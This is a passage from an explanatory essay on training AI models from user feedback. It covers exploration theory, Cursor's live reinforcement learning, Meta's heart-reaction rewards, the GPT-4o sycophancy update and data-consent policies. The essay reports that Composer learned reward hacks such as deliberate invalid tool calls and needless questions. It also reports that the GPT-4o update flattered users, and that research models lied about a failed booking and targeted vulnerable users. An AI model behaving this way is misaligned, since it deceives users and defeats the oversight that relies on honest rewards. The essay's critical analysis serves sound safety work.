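Assuming each comparison takes a user 20 seconds, 200,000 comparisons take about 1,111 hours of users' time, and 20,000 take about 111. Careful reading takes far longer. Annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study needed seven minutes for long answers, and at that rate the totals would be about 23,300 and 2,330 hours. If the projection held, a million comparisons at 20 seconds each would take about 5,600 hours, and a billion would take about 5.6 million.

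Worse answers could offset some of this. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, a user who compared A and B lost 0.055 on average, including the effort of reading. Across 200,000 users, that would total 11,000. If the 20,000 informative comparisons were so odd that every user ended up with an answer as bad as C's, each would lose 0.33 including reading, for a total of 6,600. The total loss would still be smaller, but it would fall on a tenth as many people, and each of them would lose six times as much.

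### How optimism can get stuck

Choosing pairs deliberately can also give poor results. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some optimistic methods can have linear regret over very long periods, meaning that users keep losing about the same amount in every round.

The paper's example has three responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An existing method called VPO draws both responses in a comparison from the current policy and measures how promising each one is against a fixed benchmark. If the benchmark is the good response and all three are equally likely at first, there is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison leaves the good one out. VPO then has no evidence about how the bad responses compare with the benchmark, so its optimistic estimates rate them much higher than the benchmark and it draws them again.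 A vote between two bad responses gives no information about how either compares with the good one, so the uncertainty that led VPO to draw them never shrinks.

Li and Yan show that the chance of drawing the good response can fall to about *e*<sup>−*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the highest possible score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. There is then at least a 16% chance that users lose at least half a point per round for *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds when *r*/β is 10 and 243 million when it is 20. Companies tend to use small penalties, which make this ratio large. Li and Yan cite β values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

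Li and Yan show that the obvious solution, drawing one of the two responses from a fixed model such as the original one, can also fail. If the original model mostly writes bad responses, almost any new response beats them, and the votes can't show which of two good responses is better.

They instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure promise against the latest policy instead of a fixed benchmark. As the policy improves, so does its opponent, and the comparisons stay informative. The upper limit they prove on total regret grows with the number of rounds *T* as

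$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

With no penalty, this is the square root of *T*, and when β is 1, it is *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. The limits for earlier methods grew as the square root of *T*, but were multiplied by a factor that could be exponentially large. Li and Yan's proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, so it doesn't directly apply to an assistant that answers different questions.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also compares each new policy with the previous one, but uses a form of Thompson sampling instead of optimism. This should suit companies, which often compare a new version of an assistant with the old one anyway. Both responses also come from recent versions, whereas comparing with the original model would give someone an answer the company already knows is out of date.

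### Whether varied users make exploration unnecessary

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current user, who would rather have the option that looks best now. A greedy algorithm avoids this burden by always choosing that option, but it can settle on a poor one early and never try a better one.

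Varied users can prevent this. Suppose an assistant gives most cyclists the short answer but gives the long one to anyone who mentions the beach. It tries both answers without deliberately exploring, because each looks best for some users. If its model of users' preferences applies what it learns from one group to the other, the votes can also correct its mistakes about both groups.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that a greedy algorithm choosing between two options can reach the best possible rate of regret if the situations it encounters vary enough. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) goes further, showing that under similar conditions a greedy algorithm nearly matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. The 2017 paper also proposes Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedy and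 switches to exploring only if the data suggest it needs to. In simulations, Greedy-First outperformed standard methods such as Thompson sampling while exploring less.

These results assume that the value of each option depends linearly on the user's situation. The algorithm also observes a numerical reward, whereas an assistant gets only a vote. More importantly, an assistant can write an almost unlimited number of responses. If no prompt leads the current model to mention rip currents, its users' votes can't show that swimmers want the warning, however varied those users are.

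Language models have another source of variety, which is their own randomness. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, studied a policy that trusts the current reward estimates without adding any bonus for uncertainty. The penalty for moving away from the original model makes the best policy random:

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$$

Here π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the original model's probability of writing response *y*, *r*(*y*) is the estimated score between 0 and 1, and η is 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. No response can become more than *e*<sup>η</sup> times rarer than it was under the original model. If the original model gave the surf warning 10% of the time, a policy with η = 1 still gives it at least 3.7% of the time. With η = 10, the minimum is about once in 220,000 responses.

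Wu and colleagues proved that this policy's total regret grows very slowly, with the logarithm of *T*, and in simulations the policy performed about as well as more complicated methods. But their bound on the regret also contains the factor *e*<sup>η</sup>, which is about 22,000 when η is 10. More importantly for users, the method draws one response from the current policy and the other from the original model, and the regret counts only the first. Someone who relied on the second would lose more than the regret measures.

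Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, compared the guarantees for greedy and optimistic methods. The greedy method has the stronger guarantee when the penalty is strong, and deliberate exploration has the stronger one when it is weak. For a version of the problem with numerical rewards, the greedy limit contains the factor *e*<sup>2η</sup>, which is 7.4 when η is 1 and about 485 million when η is 10. (These are upper limits, so the actual regret may be much lower.)

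I doubt variety is enough for a general assistant. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the prompts covered many subjects and the model sampled its responses at random, yet choosing the pair deliberately worked better than picking one at random. Variety does give a company a reason to explore sparingly, especially if the company keeps its model close to the original.

### Deciding not to ask

A company can save the most effort by not showing a comparison at all. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, designed an algorithm called AURORA that limits both regret and the number of questions. For each prompt, it works as follows:

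1. It keeps every model of people's preferences that is consistent enough with the answers so far.
2. It lists the response that each of these models considers best.
3. If they all name the same response, it gives that response and asks nothing.
4. If they name different ones, it draws two from the list and asks which is better.

AURORA at first draws from the list with equal probability. Once its estimate of total regret passes a threshold, it favours responses with higher estimated values. In the simplest case, the probability of drawing a response whose estimated value is *g* below the highest is 1/(*K* + γ*g*), where *K* is the number of responses and γ sets how strongly the algorithm favours the best one. The response with the highest estimated value gets the remaining probability. If A, B and C have estimated values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and γ is 20, the algorithm draws A 69% of the time,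 B 20% and C 11%.

How much AURORA has to ask depends on the gap Δ, the smallest lead that the best response has over any other. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of responses, the limits are

$$\text{regret}\lesssim\min\left\{\sqrt{T},\ \frac{d}{\Delta}\right\}\qquad \text{questions}\lesssim\min\left\{T,\ \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

The number *d*, called the eluder dimension, measures how many comparisons in a row can each have a result that the earlier ones don't settle. If *d* is 5 and Δ is 0.2, the second formula gives 625 questions, however many prompts arrive. If the lead is ten times smaller, so that Δ is 0.02, the formula gives 62,500 questions, a hundred times as many.

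Sekhari and colleagues also proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. For any method whose regret is never worse than about √(*KT*), there is a problem with a gap of √(*K*/*T*) on which the method must ask a number of questions proportional to *T*. With four responses and a million prompts, that gap is 0.002. A company facing such a problem has to keep asking questions or give up the regret guarantee.

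For a chat assistant, I think giving up the guarantee is clearly right in that case. Getting the second-best response makes a user only 0.002 worse off, while reading a second answer made them 0.03 worse off in the earlier example. The theory requires so many questions partly because its measure of regret ignores the effort of answering them. A company that counted this effort would show either response without asking users to compare them.

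*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) addresses a practical weakness in AURORA, whose limits grow with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. The paper's algorithm asks only when its uncertainty about the result exceeds a threshold, and its limits don't depend on how many responses there are.

They also tested a practical version by training a seven-billion-parameter model on about 62,000 comparisons. The model learned from the recorded preference where it was uncertain and from its own prediction elsewhere. It used about half the recorded preferences and scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a set of standard tests than a model trained on all the preferences. However, a model that is confident but wrong will train on its own mistake instead of asking a person.

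Ji and colleagues' theory can also understate what users lose. They draw one of the two responses at random from all those available and leave it out of the regret, on the grounds that users will choose the response they prefer. As with weak regret, this is reasonable for birthday messages but not for tax advice. They also mention earlier work that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward each time the system asks for feedback. This is closer to what a chat company needs because it accounts for the user's effort.

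### Sending each prompt to the right model

A company with several models can also use comparisons to learn which model should answer each kind of prompt, a task known as routing. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies how to use a fixed number of comparisons for routing.

After a short phase of random comparisons, their method estimates the probability *m* that one model beats another on a given kind of prompt. It then compares each pair of models with a frequency proportional to *m*(1 − *m*). This value is 0.09 if one model wins 90% of the time and 0.25 if the two are evenly matched, so the method compares the evenly matched pair 2.8 times as often. The lopsided pair needs fewer comparisons because a few votes are enough to identify the winner.

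Roy and colleagues' method differs from infomax, which favours pairs whose probability is uncertain. Their method would keep comparing two models even after thousands of votes had shown that they were evenly matched. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't take into account how many votes each pair already has, and that it never entirely stops testing clearly poor models.

Roy and colleagues tested the method by replaying recorded votes. On MT-Bench, whose questions fall into eight categories, the ranking it learned from 100 comparisons agreed with nearly 80% of the votes, while a ranking learned from random comparisons did only slightly better than guessing. The method also did much better than random comparisons on about 33,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. But on a newer collection, limited to five strong models including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, neither approach did much better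 than guessing after 300 comparisons. They suggest that the leading models are now so close that broad categories such as "writing" no longer predict which will win. When all the models are nearly equal, the method compares every pair about equally often, so it can't improve on random choice.

A company choosing among today's best models probably faces conditions closer to those in the newer collection. It may gain more from describing prompts in finer detail than from choosing better pairs to compare.

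In Roy and colleagues' simulations, double Thompson sampling sometimes did worse than random comparisons, although it had been the best method in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment. The tasks were very different: Roy and colleagues used three to five options, while Dwaracherla and colleagues used 100 responses. Roy and colleagues also judged each method only by its final ranking, whereas researchers developed Thompson sampling to keep losses low along the way. Here the losses come from people reading bad answers, which a company can ignore if it pays annotators but not if it asks its users.

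### What the theory leaves out when users are live

Most of these algorithms assume that each answer arrives before the next question. On a busy assistant, thousands of users might see comparisons before the first votes affect the model. If the system chose all those comparisons using the same outdated estimates, it could ask the same question thousands of times. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues deal with part of this problem by choosing a batch of comparisons that are informative as a group and collecting the answers in parallel. Batching doesn't help with evidence that takes longer to arrive, such as whether users come back.

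Safety also limits which responses a company may show users. The theory assumes that every candidate response is acceptable to show, but the ones reward models disagree about most may be unlike anything the company has tested. Such a response could be a strange poem, but it could also recommend a dangerous dose of medicine. A company should remove unsafe candidates first, then choose the most informative pair from the rest. Because users never see the removed responses, the company needs experts to judge a sample of them to learn whether its filter is too strict.

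People's tastes also change. AURORA assumes fixed preferences and stops requesting comparisons once its remaining models agree, so it would not detect a later change in users' preferences. Choosing a small share of comparisons at random, even on questions that seem settled, would reveal such changes. It would also provide the ordinary sample of responses needed for launch decisions.

The theory also treats all questions as equally burdensome, though comparing two long answers that disagree about the facts takes much more effort than comparing two greetings. A company could measure that effort on the same scale as the benefit and ask only when the expected benefit is greater. But at the scale of a large assistant, this rule would permit almost any question. A burden of 0.03 on one user would be matched by an average improvement of just 0.000003 in each of 10,000 later answers. The person who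 answers does all the work and gets almost none of the benefit, which is another reason to limit how often the company asks any one person.

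## Training on live feedback, and how it goes wrong

A company can train its assistant on users' votes, ratings or records of behaviour, release the new version to the same users, and then train on their reactions. With each round, the model gets better at whatever the company measures, including flattery if users reward it. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each described what happened when they trained on feedback from a live product.

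### Cursor's autocomplete

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. The company can learn from which suggestions programmers accept and reject without asking them anything, though whether they agreed to this is a separate question. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company used this data in 2025 to reduce bad suggestions, which break a programmer's concentration.

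GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, had used a small separate model to score each situation, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to stay quiet. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

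$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model acts partly at random, and training makes each action more or less likely according to the reward it earned:

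$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

Here *J* is the average reward, θ is the model's parameters, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* when the code is in state *s*. The last term contains the probability that the model takes that action. The formula holds only for actions chosen by the current model, so after every update Cursor needs new data from the updated model (on-policy data). Releasing a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

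The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the benefit came from seeing fewer bad ones. If they had previously accepted 20 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 20 and reject about 59 instead of 80.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor has since applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out instructions by editing files and running commands. Companies mostly train such models in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop that uses real programmers instead:

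1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model's weights to increase the reward.
3. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users.

The whole loop takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3% less time. The gains are useful but modest, and the shorter wait may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

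Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, for example, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

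The second hack was harder to spot because it resembled good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Cursor does want it to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many questions, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, though it hasn't published the new formula.

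Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, and this works well because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. But a programmer who has asked for a change and gets another question still has the work to do.

### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live feedback creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and processes the data. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object if it isn't, so each attempted hack helps the company find a flaw to fix.

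As they state, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. Reward hacking happens when it doesn't. Programmers presumably disliked both the broken tool calls and the needless questions, but the reward didn't reflect this because Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool calls and not penalizing needless questions. Engineers had to notice the problem and fix it. Users' complaints can help engineers do this, but only if someone reviews the complaints separately from the reward.

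Programming is also a favourable case for this argument, because Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit and code that doesn't run is hard to miss. But a security hole might go unnoticed for months, and the edit would count as a success until then. The argument is weakest when the model raises its reward by influencing the user's judgement, because someone who enjoys being flattered won't report the flattery as a bug.

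### Hearts at Meta

Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, which are among the easiest kinds of feedback for users to give and appear on about one response in a thousand. Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicts the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation. They trained it on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that it had enough positive cases to learn from.

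Meta first checked how well the model predicted hearts. It had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the predicted probabilities for each version, and compared the averages with the changes in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. Meta can therefore predict whether a new version will attract more hearts before any user sees it, which could spare users some bad versions. But a response can earn more hearts without being more useful, so the correlation doesn't show that the model predicts usefulness.

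Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant. Each used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both learned from expert annotators. Only the weight on predicted hearts varied. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
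|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both heart-trained versions. Han and colleagues say the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. They favour the lower weight, although its smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million responses.

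The heart-trained versions wrote more cheerfully, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving, and one high-scoring response answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

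The goodbyes were the most visible fault but probably contributed little to the extra hearts. If messages containing "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, increasing them from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Removing every unnecessary goodbye would still leave the model less helpful than before.

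### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a similar trade by accident in April 2025 and released the result to all ChatGPT users. The update to GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It combined several changes, including a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

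OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights, but an invented example shows how changes that each look harmless can together favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on signals based on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. The flattering answer gets the higher total only if the approval signals carry more than 40% of the weight. If three changes each move 15% of the weight to approval, the honest answer still scores higher after one or two of them, but the flattering answer scores higher after all three.

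The A/B tests looked good because the people who tried the update liked it, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings counted in these tests as well as in the training. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. Only the company's expert testers had doubts. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy.

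OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should hold back an update that users seemed to like. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting A/B tests and automated evaluations over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This partly supports Cursor's argument, because feedback from ordinary users helped to reveal the fault within days. But users' ratings had also helped to cause the fault, and the model had passed its A/B test because users rated it well.

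OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release and, in some cases, to run trials with volunteers.

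### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI's most direct response was to penalize sycophancy in training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

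Penalising flattery directly is more reliable than counting on other rewards to outweigh it. However, a model can learn to avoid only the flattery that a grader detects, so a lower score on the measure used in training is weak evidence that the model flatters less. The live figures are better evidence because they come from a random sample of real responses, although OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model judged them.

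OpenAI also kept learning from its users with GPT-5, which included a router that chooses a model for each prompt. The company trains the router continuously on signals that include users' preferences, when they switch models, and measured correctness. Measured correctness gives the router at least some evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval.

In a forum post, Newgas recalls many complaints about the change and calls to bring back the old model. Newgas also thinks OpenAI botched the launch, leaving people with lower usage limits and less capable models, so the complaints don't show how many people simply missed the flattery.

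In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how it should respond to people in distress. It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Experts helped decide what a good response was, which makes sense when users may be in no state to judge. OpenAI is also still working on sycophancy. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, it is putting growing emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when it should.

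### Why people rate better help lower

Approval and benefit can diverge for reasons other than flattery. For example, people may mark an assistant down because it makes them think. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, a Microsoft Research study, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers each write two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that asked about their readers and goals, then helped them break the task into parts, before it wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window beside an editable document, which everyone used for the second brief.

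The questions led to slightly better writing. An AI judge scored the first briefs 0.09 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and human raters found a larger improvement in a sample of 107 essays from both tasks. But the people who answered the questions rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported a heavier mental workload.

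Their low ratings may have been reasonable. They had spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the other group, and someone who needs only an adequate brief might sensibly prefer to save the time. But some of the benefit came after they had given their ratings. On the second brief, when the assistant asked no questions, they took about as long as the other group and still wrote slightly better. In a survey three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group, although only about half of the participants responded.

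A company that trained on these ratings would teach its assistant to stop asking questions, whereas Composer's reward encouraged too many. Neither company could find the right number of questions from one measure, because a question takes the user's time immediately and improves the work later.

People also dislike being contradicted. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a study in which 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. They gave the version told to put accuracy before agreement an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with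 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

The two most agreeable versions did not score significantly better than the model without special instructions. That model already agreed with users often, so more flattery may not have increased approval. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to the way the model expressed it. If it was the tone, a company could make its assistant more tactful without making it less accurate. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 38 sessions with an AI system that reviews research papers, where users who found it more critical also found it less helpful.

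People's expectations of a model also affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models and a page describing its abilities. The description was accurate for a third of them and described a better or worse model for the rest. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

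People who had read the flattering description began with a higher opinion of the model than those who had read the unflattering one, and the gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the work depended on which model they had really used and not on the description. Changes in their opinions showed a different pattern. On two rating scales, these are the standardised effects, where 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the first column goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the rating:

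| What might explain the change in opinion | Usefulness and ease of use | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

Neither figure for quality is distinguishable from zero, but people may still respond to quality. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30, no worse than the raters correlated with one another). Noise in the scores would make any real connection look weaker. The results are also limited to models from 2025 or earlier and to use within a single session.

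A company should be wary of comparing ratings before and after a publicised launch, because the publicity may change users' expectations. An A/B test avoids most of this problem if users don't know which version they have, since expectations should then be about equal in both groups. Volunteers who sign up to try a new model know that it is new, so the company should treat their ratings with more caution.

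A thumbs down can reveal a harm only to the extent that the user has recognised it, and people sometimes give a good rating because they haven't yet discovered the harm. Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates in conversations where Claude's users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. The rates were well below average where users had acted against their own values on the basis of Claude's words or judgements, and many of those users had expressed regret.

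### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Researchers had warned of more serious problems before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models such as Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they generated conversations between the models and these users, then trained the models on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

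In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. When only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging it, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

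The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about the result and began talking users out of their trips.

These results showed what such training can do under conditions designed to bring out bad behaviour. The researchers had instructed some simulated users to reward it, and the models were small and are now old. The GPT-4o update came five months later and confirmed part of the concern in a real product, where thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one reward among several. But OpenAI described general flattery and gave no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI also reported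 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Memory could also supply the kind of personal detail that Williams and colleagues' models used to target users.

More recent evidence suggests that training for other goals alongside users' approval helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to, for example, make a moral judgement on the user's behalf, and had the reward model choose among up to 32 responses to each. It chose responses that did so about as often as random selection would have. Users' ratings seem to favour such responses, and although the reward model didn't, it didn't discourage them either.

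### Checks a team can run

A company that trains on approval should keep separate rewards for accuracy and safety, and prevent approval from making up for a loss in either. Weights alone don't prevent that. Suppose a useful answer scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for predicted hearts, and an answer that ends in an early goodbye scores 0.5 and 0.9. With Meta's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.58 for the first answer and 0.62 for the second. If the company first rejects any answer that scores below 0.6 for helpfulness, only the useful answer remains. Han and colleagues suggest a constraint of this kind for future work.

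The accuracy reward should rely on evidence that the user's opinion can't affect. In the booking scenario, the company could check the tool's record for a booking. For factual questions, it could test whether the model abandons a correct answer when a simulated user disagrees. The company should also score attempts to avoid a task, such as Composer's broken tool calls, instead of discarding them.

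Detecting a sudden change in a common behaviour takes far fewer responses than detecting a change in a rare rating. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, a team at Meta would need about 1.7 million responses per version to detect the 9.7% rise in hearts. It would need only about 1,300 per version to detect the rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0%, and it could generate them from stored prompts without showing them to anyone. The team wouldn't have to guess the right word in advance if software compared the frequency of every word between versions. That software could flag both the goodbyes and the mentions of goblins that spread through OpenAI's models, though comparing thousands of words would require a stricter threshold and more responses.

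Teams should also count how often the model takes certain actions, such as editing a file, asking a question, refusing, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. They should compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the version just before it. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours makes about 33 releases a week. If each release lowered some measure of quality by 0.5%, too little for most tests to detect, the measure would fall by 15% over the week.

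Delayed outcomes arrive too late for a five-hour training loop, but a company can use them to check whether its fast rewards still predict longer-term results. It could keep a small group of users on an older version for a month and compare them with users of the new version on how much of their code survives, how often they come back to fix a problem and whether they still use the product. If the new version gets more hearts but does no better on these measures, the company should reduce the weight on hearts. The comparison will be noisy. Continued use shouldn't be the only outcome measured, since people may keep using an assistant because it flatters them.

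Experts should review conversations without seeing the users' ratings, and the company should keep some of the experts' judgements out of training. Once the company trains the model on a reviewer's scores, those scores become another target and are no longer an independent check. Reviewers need a random sample plus extra conversations on subjects such as health and personal crises. If a model mistreats 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them.

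Before testing, the team should also decide which reviewer findings will stop a release. OpenAI's testers warned the company in time, but it had no rule for weighing their warning against a favourable A/B test.

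## Consent: what users are told and what they can refuse

When people vote on a response, companies collect the conversation along with the vote, even from some people who have opted out of training. Suppose the San Francisco cyclist has turned off training in ChatGPT's settings. They ask whether the cold wind will set off their asthma, mention that their friend Maya is just out of hospital and can't ride far, and tap the thumbs up under a helpful answer about jackets. Under OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may now train its models on that entire conversation, including the asthma and Maya's stay in hospital, despite the opt-out.

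### What a click hands over

OpenAI trains on conversations from its Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Voice chats and the extra data that Codex can draw from a programmer's working environment have separate settings. In its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work, OpenAI may use sessions to improve its models even if the user has opted out. It says this helps to guard against cyber misuse.

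Anthropic asks each user whether it can train on their chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide. After that date, they had to answer to keep using Claude, but they could still refuse.

A thumb overrides that answer too. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It first removes the link to the user's ID, and it doesn't combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives 30 days as the limit for erasing an ordinary chat that the user has deleted, so the company can keep a rated one about 60 times as long. (Anthropic used to keep feedback for ten years.)

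Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to train on users' chats while a setting called Keep activity is on. When it is off, Google doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. Google then also collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Google says this context helps it understand the feedback. But a user who rates an answer about jackets in the evening could also share a medical letter they uploaded that morning.

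| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on ordinary chats? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the user allows it, apart from chats flagged for safety | Yes, while Keep activity is on |
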